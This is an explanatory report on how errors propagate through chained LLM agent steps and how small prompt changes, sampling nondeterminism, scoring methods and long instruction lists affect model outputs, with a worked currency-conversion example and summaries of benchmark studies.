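# Error propagation in chained LLM agent steps and the sensitivity of outputs to small prompt changes

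## How an agent chain works and where a step can go wrong

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over several steps, often by calling other software. Examples include coding assistants and research tools that search the web and write up what they find. At each step, the model reads text from earlier steps, so a wrong figure in an early step can make later calculations wrong too. Error propagation is the effect of an error at one step on the outputs of later steps. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output when the wording or format of its instructions changes but their meaning does not. In an agent, a small difference in how someone phrases an instruction can produce the first error, and the later steps then work from it.

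### What the model reads at each step

A language model takes in text and writes more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The prompt is the text that a person or a program sends to the model. Developers usually put standing instructions, such as a role or an output format, in a system prompt. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a separate field for the system prompt in requests to Claude models. Context is everything the model reads before it answers: instructions, earlier messages, documents and the results of tools.

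The model retains nothing between requests, so by default the developer's program sends the full conversation history each time. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the history instead. The developer can also include earlier replies that the model never produced, so experimenters can easily insert an error and see what follows.

A tool call works through the same channel. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for instance a database query, and the developer's code runs the query. The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The program then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. This loop repeats until the model answers without asking for another tool or stops for another reason, such as a length limit. A step is one model call and any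 tool call it makes. After twenty steps, the context holds the results of all twenty, including any wrong ones, unless the program removes them.

An agent chain is a sequence of steps, by one agent or several, in which later steps depend on earlier outputs. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, where a developer's code fixes the order of the calls, from agents, where the model decides what to do next. In the guide's simplest workflow, prompt chaining, each call processes the output of the previous one. This report counts both workflows and agents as agent chains because an error can pass from one step to the next in either.

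At a hand-off, one step's output becomes another step's input, and designs differ a good deal in what they pass on. A single agent in a loop carries its whole history forward. In the pipelines that *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines, each agent receives only its predecessor's text, without source documents or confidence scores. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a main agent that delegates work to subagents, each of which may use tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of one or two thousand. A short hand-off can leave out earlier mistakes, but it can also leave out the detail a later step would need to spot any that remain.

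### Why an output changes

Suppose a developer runs a step on Monday and gets 550, then edits a few words of the prompt, runs it again on Tuesday and gets 500. The edit is a likely cause, but the result could have changed without it.

One possible cause is random sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. At a temperature setting of zero, it takes the most likely token, and above zero it makes a weighted random draw (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, which in theory gives the same text every time. Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical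 for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is limited numerical precision, which means that adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions. Other people's traffic can therefore change which token the model picks when two candidates are close. When Thinking Machines ran the test with software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above zero, this numerical variation matters for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

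An error can propagate even within one step, because the model conditions everything it writes on the tokens before it, so a single different token can change what follows. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this effect is strongest in models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In these models, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and change the accuracy of the result.

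Developers now have fewer ways to turn off random sampling. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request that changes the temperature, and a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to omit the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off.

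Prompt sensitivity is a second possible cause. For example, a developer replaces "convert all amounts to US dollars" with "give all amounts in USD", and the model responds differently to the new wording. Measuring this effect requires a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that for gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, about 24% of outputs at temperature zero were distinct when the prompt stayed the same, compared with 57% when it varied slightly. Only the difference between these figures can be attributed to the prompt changes. The figures also measure differences in text, and two different texts can contain the same answer.

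The third possibility is an ignored instruction, one that is in the context but that the output does not carry out. Sampling and prompt sensitivity explain differences between outputs, whereas an ignored instruction is a fault in a single output, which a reader can find by comparing it with the prompt. The categories overlap. For example, if a model converts the currency in nineteen runs out of twenty, it ignored the instruction in the other run, and sampling determined which run failed. Rewording the prompt might lower the count to fifteen. Anthropic tells developers to plan for such failures. It says that a system prompt instruction about how a reply should begin does not guarantee that the reply will begin that way, and its sample program, which asks for the letter of a multiple-choice answer, rejects any reply other than A, B or C.

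Repeated runs are what separate these cases. Imagine a model that converts the currency in 80% of runs under either wording, so that the wording has no effect at all. With one run of each, there is a 32% chance that exactly one of the two converts ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$), and the developer will credit or blame the edit for it. Running each version many times and comparing the rates removes most of that risk. A further batch with the instruction deleted shows whether the sentence does anything, since a model might convert some amounts unprompted. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, has separate modes for the first two jobs: one sends an identical prompt three to twenty times, and another makes minor changes to the prompt. (Its description of temperature zero as deterministic is too strong, given the Feynman test.)

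A gap of a few points in accuracy between two single runs could be noise. *M-GATE* (2026), a language and translation benchmark, cites earlier measurements in which repeats at fixed settings moved accuracy by that much. Individual results can also vary while the total stays steady. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5 each scored close to 96% overall, yet the number of valid test cases varied for 10 of the 43 requirements. A steady total is reassuring when comparing models, but less so in a chain, because the next step reads one particular output rather than the average.

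### An invented example

A step can also fail in places other than its instructions. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of failure across 12 parts of an agent system, including ambiguous goals, outdated memory, failed tool calls and missing information from other agents. It also sorts the failures by whether they occur during planning or execution, because a failure that appears during execution may originate in the plan. The list has no separate entry for ignored instructions, which is a little surprising because this failure is common.

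In an invented example, a chain of four steps has to report how a company's revenue changed in dollars. The company's accounts show revenue of 500 million euros, and the exchange rate is 1.10 dollars to the euro. Last year's figure, already in dollars, was 520 million. The prompt for step one includes the sentence "convert all amounts to US dollars", but the model skips the conversion and passes on a table with the number 500 and no currency label.

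| Step | Task | Output if step one converts | Output if step one does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract | Copy this year's revenue and convert it to dollars | 550 | 500 |
| 2. Compute | Compare it with last year's 520 | Rise of 5.8% | Fall of 3.8% |
| 3. Write | Describe the change | Revenue rose | Revenue fell |
| 4. Review | Check the report against the table and the calculation | Approved | Approved |

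Steps two, three and four all work correctly. The subtraction is right, the prose matches it, and the reviewer finds no inconsistency because there is none in the text it reads. The reviewer would need the original filing or a currency label to catch the mistake. *The Hallucination Snowball* opens with a similar case, in which a cost figure of $71.2 billion (the true value is $63.1 billion) passes from researcher to analyst to writer to reviewer.

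The size of the initial error doesn't reliably predict how much it will affect the final answer. The number 500 is about 9% too low, which might not matter much in a rough estimate of the company's size. But the growth rate depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so the same error turns a rise into a fall.

An error in a chain can change the result, be corrected, or make no difference. The error in the example changes the result, but small changes to the example would produce the other two outcomes. If the table kept the label "EUR" next to the 500, the second step could read the label and convert the figure before subtracting. A gate, which is a check at a hand-off that can stop or correct an output before the next step reads it, could also catch the error. A line of code that rejects any currency other than dollars would be enough. If the client only wanted to know whether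 revenue exceeded 400 million dollars, the answer would be yes with either number, so the error would make no difference. The wrong figure would still be in the context, though, and would affect the answer to a follow-up question about growth.

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) makes a similar three-way distinction, using a ratio that summarises how factual errors change along a chain. A ratio below one means the errors shrink overall, a ratio near one means they persist, and a ratio above one means they grow. The ratio tracks false content in the agents' outputs, while the three fates describe the final result, so the two can differ. In the 400-million version of the example, the chain preserves the error completely but still gives the right answer.

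### The product rule and the disputed questions

Reasoning about long chains usually starts with the product rule for independent events. Step accuracy is the probability that a single step does its task correctly. If all $n$ steps must succeed, each has step accuracy $p$, and the steps fail independently, the chain succeeds with probability $p^n$. For example, a chain of ten steps with 99% step accuracy succeeds 90.4% of the time.

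The rule rests on two assumptions that the example already puts under strain. It treats every error as fatal, so it leaves no room for errors that a later step corrects or that make no difference. It also takes independence for granted. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) uses the rule for a single pass through a series of tool calls but drops independence between attempts: the record of a failed attempt stays in the context, and the model's error rate on the retry is higher. Dropping the first assumption makes long chains look better than the rule predicts, and dropping the second in this way makes them look worse. Which effect dominates in practice is an empirical matter, and researchers read the evidence differently. They differ on several connected questions:

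- Does a reworded prompt change a model's answers, or mainly the scores those answers receive? A crude grader that expects "Queens, New York" will mark "New York City" wrong.
- Why do models leave out instructions that are in the context? Anthropic reports that accurate recall declines as the context grows, but a model can also skip an instruction in a short prompt.
- Do errors multiply at a steady rate as a chain gets longer, as the product rule implies?
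- Do a model's own errors make its later errors likelier? *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula in which the failure probability at step $t$ is $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the failure probability with a clean context and $c$ is the strength of the effect. If $c$ is zero the rate stays flat. The paper does not estimate $c$ from data.
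- How does an error get from one step to the next, and what decides whether a later step corrects it? *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced most unrecoverable failures in its pipelines to a flawed plan in the very first step.
- Which remedies work? Capital letters and repetition can only help if the wording of the instruction was the problem, while a gate can stop a bad output whatever caused it, provided that the gate can recognise one.

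## Whether small prompt changes alter a model's answers or only its scores

Most measurements of prompt sensitivity come from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. Researchers ask a model the same questions in several wordings or formats and compare its scores. A score depends on both the text the model writes and the rule used to mark it, so a swing in scores could come from either. Some researchers take the large swings they have found as a sign that models are fragile, while others think most of the swing comes from crude marking. The difference matters for an agent chain because the next step receives the model's text, not a score.

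### The case that models are fragile

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts while keeping their meaning the same, an approach known as FormatSpread. The prompts were few-shot, with a few solved examples before each question. On LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and extra training on following instructions did not remove the effect. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it would work for another, so a benchmark that tests every model in the same format may favour models that happen to do well in that format.

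In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models newer than LLaMA-2 with a smaller change. They varied only the character between one solved example and the next, trying 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and the worst character on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions; and commonsense-QA, which tests everyday knowledge.

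| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | commonsense-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The gaps are often large but vary widely. The choice of character changes Qwen2.5-7B's score by 23.5 points on MMLU but by less than 2 on ARC-Challenge. On commonsense-QA, the larger Llama has a wider gap than the smaller one.

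GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, had the widest gap of any model on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Much of this gap comes from the question mark and the colon, without which its scores range from 61.0% to 78.6%. The exclamation mark gave three of the four open models their best MMLU score but gave GPT-4o its third worst, which fits the earlier finding that good formats don't carry over well between models.

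Su and colleagues also looked at what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B during a lookup task, in which the model has to find a given key in a list and return the value beside it. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They measured the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs the earlier tokens in its context. Attention on the correct key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. This measurement doesn't depend on how answers are scored, so at least on this task the separator changes how the model processes the prompt.

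### Treating the model as a function

Liu and Chu (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how much its output can change when a rewording changes its input.

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. A layer produces the vector $\mathbf{h}_0$ from one prompt and $\mathbf{h}_1$ from a rewording, and the difference between them is $\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0$. The output of interest is $\log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$, the log probability that the model gives to a particular next token $y$, such as the letter of the correct option.

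If the two vectors are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in the output with a straight line:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{h}$$

The gradient, $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi$, records how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the vector changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product of two vectors cannot be larger than the product of their lengths, which gives an upper limit:

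$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})| \le \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

A rewording therefore has little effect if the gradient is small enough or if the model maps both prompts to nearly the same point. For example, with a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 2, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, which is a change of about 10% in the probability. At a distance of 40 the limit is 2, and the probability could change by up to about sevenfold.

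Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 open models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained an image classifier, in which pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In the language models, prompts with the same meaning moved apart. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this growth, so the limit rose.

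The comparison with the image classifier is less reliable than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. Some of the growth in distance may occur because vectors get longer in later layers. The straight-line approximation also becomes less reliable as the distance increases, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

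A high limit doesn't guarantee a large change, so Liu and Chu also tried an intervention. Partway through the model, they replaced the vector from one prompt with the vector from its rewording and let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the intervention, a factor of about 12 in the probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through reduced the difference to 1.66, and doing so three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This supports their account, but not very strongly, because copying part of one run's internal state into another would bring the outputs closer under almost any theory.

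The same measurements give some idea of which edits are risky. In most comparisons, typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to how models split text into tokens, since a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens intact.

These results all concern the probability of a token, which can change a lot without changing the answer. If the probability of the correct letter falls from 90% to 60%, the model still picks it. Liu and Chu also report that in most of their models, the template explained more of the variation in a token's raw score than the question did. But a template that raised the raw scores of all four options equally would not change which one the model picks.

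### The case that scoring exaggerates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, accept that scores swing when prompts are reworded but dispute the cause. They point out that developers train models on instructions phrased in many ways, so it would be odd if a paraphrase caused errors. They argue that models often give the right answer in a form that the marking rule doesn't recognise.

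Multiple-choice questions are usually scored by likelihood. The scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. If the model would have begun with "The correct option is", the probabilities of the bare letters at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would have named. For open questions, a program may count the words the reply shares with a reference answer, which penalises synonyms.

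Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. They had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates for each task, varying the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for a reply. They scored the replies with the usual rules and again with an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which used the question and the correct answer to assess whether each reply was correct.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Guessing among four options would score 25%. Since the judge found about 90% of the answers correct whatever the template, the scoring method almost certainly caused the low likelihood scores.

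The ranking of the models also became steadier. Under likelihood scoring, relabelling the options from letters to numbers reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues summarise how stable the ranking is with a rank correlation, averaged over all pairs of templates, which is 1 if two templates rank the models identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. In a separate exercise, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The last column of the table gives the share of these questions that were marked the same way, right or wrong, under all 12 templates.

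| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual rule | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
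| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | no usual rule | 0.81 | 88% |

(The correlations in the first three rows cover the four open models. The other rows also include closed ones.)

The MATH row suggests that a carefully written program can score answers well. The MATH scorer simplifies expressions and treats equivalent ones as equal, and its rankings are as steady as the judge's. The choice of judge doesn't seem to matter much. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly the same averages and rankings.

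This objection probably applies to some of the separator results. Su and colleagues appear to have used likelihood scoring for the open models, since they explain that they had to switch to written answers for GPT-4o because its interface does not provide the probabilities. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, so their results can be roughly compared. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% across the separators in Su and colleagues' tests and 83% across the templates with Hua and colleagues' judge. Gemma-2 averaged 61% and 90%. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole difference, but Su and colleagues' scoring method may have missed many correct answers.

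GPT-4o's scores depended on a program that searched each reply for a letter. The first version could not parse the replies properly, so Su and colleagues wrote another. The second version would also mark a reply wrong if it did not cover that reply's format, which might explain part of the drop to 33% with the question mark. Having people or an LLM judge mark the same replies again would show how much of the drop came from wrong answers.

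A related objection applies to Liu and Chu's account, which explains the probability of an option letter as the next token, the same quantity that likelihood scoring uses. They may have explained why likelihood scores are unstable without showing that a model's written answers are also unstable.

### What a stable average hides

The case against fragility is strongest for averages and rankings, and weaker for individual answers. In Hua and colleagues' own data, human raters gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall. For the other 27%, changing the template changed whether the answer was correct. This happened with 24 of the 50 GPQA Diamond questions.

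Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how the two findings are compatible. The model's average accuracy hardly changed between templates, and Hua and colleagues emphasise its standard deviation of only 0.005. Yet the verdict changed on 7 of the 50 questions that people checked. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average.

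Different measures of prompt sensitivity can therefore disagree about the same model. Suppose that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under each of two templates. Its standard deviation across the templates is zero, and so is its spread, the gap between the best and the worst score. But the ten mistakes could be the same ten both times, or they could be ten different ones, in which case 20 answers changed between right and wrong. PromptSensiScore, a measure that Liu and Chu take from earlier work, picks this up by comparing the templates question by question:

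$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y_i - Y_j|}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of templates, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the answer under template $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. $S$ is then the share of template pairs that disagree about one question, and the overall score is the average of $S$ over all questions. In the example it is 0 if the mistakes coincide and 0.2 if they don't. (Liu and Chu report that their upper limit rises with this score within each family of models. With only two or three models per family, that is thin evidence.)

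A rough calculation converts the 73% figure into the same terms. Twelve templates make 66 pairs. On a disputed question, 11 pairs differ if one template disagrees with the other eleven, and 36 differ if the templates split six against six. With 27% of questions in dispute, the average score must lie between 0.045 and 0.147. A developer who swapped one of these templates for another at random would therefore change the correctness of between 5% and 15% of the answers, on average. That is far less than the 76 points from 2023, but a good deal more than one would expect from a standard deviation of 0.005.

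The true rate of change could be higher or lower than this. If the model chooses option B under one template and option C under another, and both are wrong, the raters record no change, although a later step would receive a different answer. Conversely, some recorded changes may come from variation between runs rather than from the template. Hua and colleagues always took the most likely token, but the Feynman test showed that some variation survives even then, and they did not report repeated runs of each template. The models are also small or inexpensive. Gemma-2 has 9 billion parameters and may often have been close to guessing on graduate-level science, which would make its answers easy to change.

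### Instructions that a program can check exactly

Hua and colleagues' objection is much weaker when the prompt asks for something a program can measure directly. If the instruction is to write at least 400 words and the reply has 380, the model has failed, even if the scorer accepts synonyms. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, has 541 prompts with instructions of this kind. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* to test what happens when the prompts vary.

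A language model wrote nine variants of every prompt. Three reword it, three add a compatible instruction, and three slightly change the task or the limit, such as from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Under the reliable@k measure, a model gets credit for a group of $k$ prompts only if it passes all of them. With the original and all nine variants, GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. The score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

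These two drops overstate sensitivity to wording, because six of the nine variants change what the prompt asks for. Dong and colleagues report results for each kind of variant separately. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for the changed tasks and 86.5% for the added instructions. Rewording alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Qwen3-0.6B's by 16.6 points, from 58.0% to 41.4%. Dong and colleagues conclude that most models handle rewordings well.

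Even these smaller drops need a baseline, since passing four prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on each prompt, it would pass all four only 84.6% of the time. Its actual figure is higher because its failures tend to fall on the same tasks. The most useful baseline is the original prompt repeated, which Dong and colleagues provide for four open models:

| Model | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, all of ten runs | Original and nine variants, all ten |
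|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B loses 20 points when the same prompt is repeated and a further 18 when the prompt changes. Repetition is a demanding baseline because the repeated runs used random sampling at a temperature of 1, while the runs with variants took the most likely token. Even so, every model did worse on the variants than on the repeated prompts. Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.2 points across the three rewordings, about half its loss from repetition. For a strong model, then, rewording an instruction seems to have a real but modest effect. Added instructions and changed tasks cause larger losses. Dong and colleagues give no repeated runs for GPT-5, so some of its 5.5-point loss could be due to chance.

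In their test, a rewording that accidentally changed the meaning would count against the model being tested, and a language model both wrote and checked the variants. The checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, however. GPT-5 also passed every prompt in 78.4% of the groups, so at most 21.6% of the groups can contain a prompt that is impossible to satisfy.

A smaller experiment by the same team shows how arbitrary the failures can be. They varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800, in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any reply that satisfied the first limit would also satisfy the second.

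It is also hard to predict which version of a prompt will fail. Dong and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence that they would follow each prompt, and the ratings predicted failure little better than chance. Familiarity of phrasing, measured by how predictable the prompt was to the model, was no better a predictor. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors did somewhat better but was still not reliable.

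Newer models have tended to do better on this test. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the models developers use now may do better than its 5.5 points. A fair test of a current model would run each wording many times, grade the replies with both a rigid rule and a judge, and record the answers as well as whether they were correct.

### Why the marking rule matters at a hand-off

None of these studies ran an agent chain, so applying their findings to chains is an inference. When one step hands its output to the next, either code or another model reads it. Code that extracts a value from the reply works like a rigid scorer, while a model that reads the whole reply is more like an LLM judge. Hua and colleagues call a drop in score an artefact when the answer was right but the scorer misread it. Inside a chain, the same misreading would pass a wrong value to the next step, causing an actual error.

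In the currency example, step one has to report revenue of 500 million euros in dollars. Suppose the model writes "$550 million" under one prompt and "€500 million (about $550 million)" after a small edit to that prompt. A person would accept both answers, and an LLM judge probably would too. But if the code at the hand-off takes the first number it finds, it passes on 550 in the first case and 500 in the second. The edit then causes the same error in later steps as skipping the conversion did, even though the model followed its instruction.

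Anthropic's sample program rejects any reply other than A, B or C, so an unexpected format produces a visible error that a developer can log or retry. Code that always finds some number gives no such error when it picks the wrong one. A parser can also recognise equivalent forms, as the MATH scorer does, but someone has to anticipate those forms first. This seems easy to get wrong, given the trouble Su and colleagues had with their first letter-finding program.

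Replacing the code with a model would remove many of these format errors, but it wouldn't help when the answer has changed. If a rewording leads step one to report 500 with no mention of euros, the model will accept the figure as readily as a strict parser would. The 5% to 15% estimated from the human ratings is more relevant here, since the next step reads a single answer and not an average.

Developers can check for both problems with the same repeated runs they use to separate a prompt edit's effect from chance. They can pass the replies through the real parser to see whether the extracted values differ. If they do, developers can read the replies to see whether the model changed its answer or only how it wrote it.

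## Why models leave instructions out

In the currency example, the model did not follow the instruction "convert all amounts to US dollars". The instruction is short and clear, so something else must explain the failure. The prompt may contain too many instructions for the model to follow them all. The model may be less reliable at applying the currency rule while it is also extracting figures. The rule may be many messages back in a long conversation, or the instructions may be in an awkward order. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they suggest different changes to the chain, such as a shorter list of rules or fewer tasks per step.

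### Too many instructions

Suppose a model follows each instruction 97% of the time, independently of the others. It then follows all of ten instructions with probability $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, and all of forty with probability $0.97^{40}$, or 30%. A model can therefore be reliable on each instruction and still miss at least one in most long prompts. This is the same product rule as before, applied to the instructions within one step instead of the steps in a chain.

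Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much larger numbers of instructions in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, using a benchmark called IFScale. The model has to write a business report that includes every keyword on a list of 10 to 500, and each keyword counts as one instruction. They tested 20 models from seven providers, and the best followed 68% of the instructions when there were 500.

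*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes three patterns of decline in the IFScale results. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of keywords, then got worse quickly and became erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, losing most at the start. With long lists, the errors were mostly omissions. A developer who keeps adding rules to a prompt gets little warning before a model with the first pattern starts to fail.

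These models are from 2025 or earlier. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 rerun of the test with much better results. A score of 68% can't improve tenfold, so the "order of magnitude" presumably refers to how many keywords a model can handle. The source is a blog post by a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation.

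Including a keyword is an unusual instruction. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests rules closer to those in ordinary prompts. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, adds between one and ten rules to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. The rules include a minimum length, an exact number of bullet points and a ban on commas. The tasks stay the same as the number of rules grows, the rules in a prompt are compatible, and a program checks whether the response follows each rule.

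The table tests the assumption of independence by comparing two predictions with how often a model followed all ten rules. The first prediction is the model's success rate when given a single rule, raised to the tenth power. The second is its average success rate per rule when given all ten, also raised to the tenth power.

| Model | One rule alone | Prediction from that rate | Each rule among ten | Prediction from that rate | All ten followed |
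|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 66% | 87% | 25% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 60% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |

Multiplying success rates measured on single rules gives predictions that are much too high, but the predictions are close when each rule's rate is measured in a prompt with ten rules. Harada and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation, with a separate rate for each type of rule. Their predictions for ten rules missed by 34 percentage points on average using rates from one-rule prompts, and by 2 points using rates from ten-rule prompts. Multiplying works well only when the rates come from prompts with the same number of rules, because adding rules lowers the success rate of each one. A developer who tests every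 instruction separately will therefore overestimate how well the full prompt works.

A given model's limit also changes with its reasoning effort. o3-mini followed all ten rules 53% of the time at low effort, 64% at medium and 78% at high. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did twice as well as DeepSeek-V3. Harada and colleagues found that R1's written reasoning goes through the rules one by one and plans for each.

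### Number or difficulty

A longer list of rules is also more likely to contain two that are hard to follow together. In a second test by Harada and colleagues, models wrote short programs under up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines to 79 characters in 97% of cases when that was the only rule, but in 2% when all six applied. GPT-4o followed all six rules in 68% of cases, so it is possible to follow them together.

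One difficult pair of rules could explain most of Claude's decline. If Claude always fails when given two particular rules together, and every combination of rules is equally common, its highest possible score is the share of sets that don't contain the pair. That share is 80% for sets of three rules, 60% for four, a third for five and zero for six. Claude scored 67%, 48% and 29% with three, four and five rules, each somewhat below the maximum. It scored 1% with six, so the pair would have to fail almost always. Harada and colleagues don't identify such a pair. One candidate is the line limit together with a rule that the file must include the MIT License notice, a block of legal text with long sentences.

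Kutomanov's main criticism of earlier benchmarks is that they cannot separate these two effects. When all the rules apply to the same text, each new rule makes the others harder to satisfy. IFScale has this problem too, since every keyword has to fit into a coherent report with all the rest. (If a model just lists the words, IFScale rejects the answer and asks again.)

His own test therefore uses rules that can't interfere with each other. The model receives a text of random nouns and a list of replacement rules, such as changing "lake" to "stone". Every rule applies to a different word, and no replacement word appears in the original text. The text has no meaning to understand. Each word is a single token, which rules out partly correct replacements, and a program can determine the right word for every position.

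Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini on 2,958 requests containing 642,430 words to replace. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the rules covered every word in the text, it could handle only 18 or 19. The number of rules therefore matters even when they don't conflict, and so does the amount of text to change.

The figure of 37 or 38 doesn't mean the model reliably follows that many rules. If a text needed 38 replacements and each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole text would be correct only 14% of the time. The measurement also covers only one small model from 2024 and a task unlike most real prompts. Replacing "lake" doesn't take the judgement needed to convert currencies, where the model must recognise which numbers are amounts of money.

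### Competition from the main task

People are more likely to forget an errand when they are busy with something else. Psychologists call this a failure of prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intention at the right moment. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether language models show a similar pattern.

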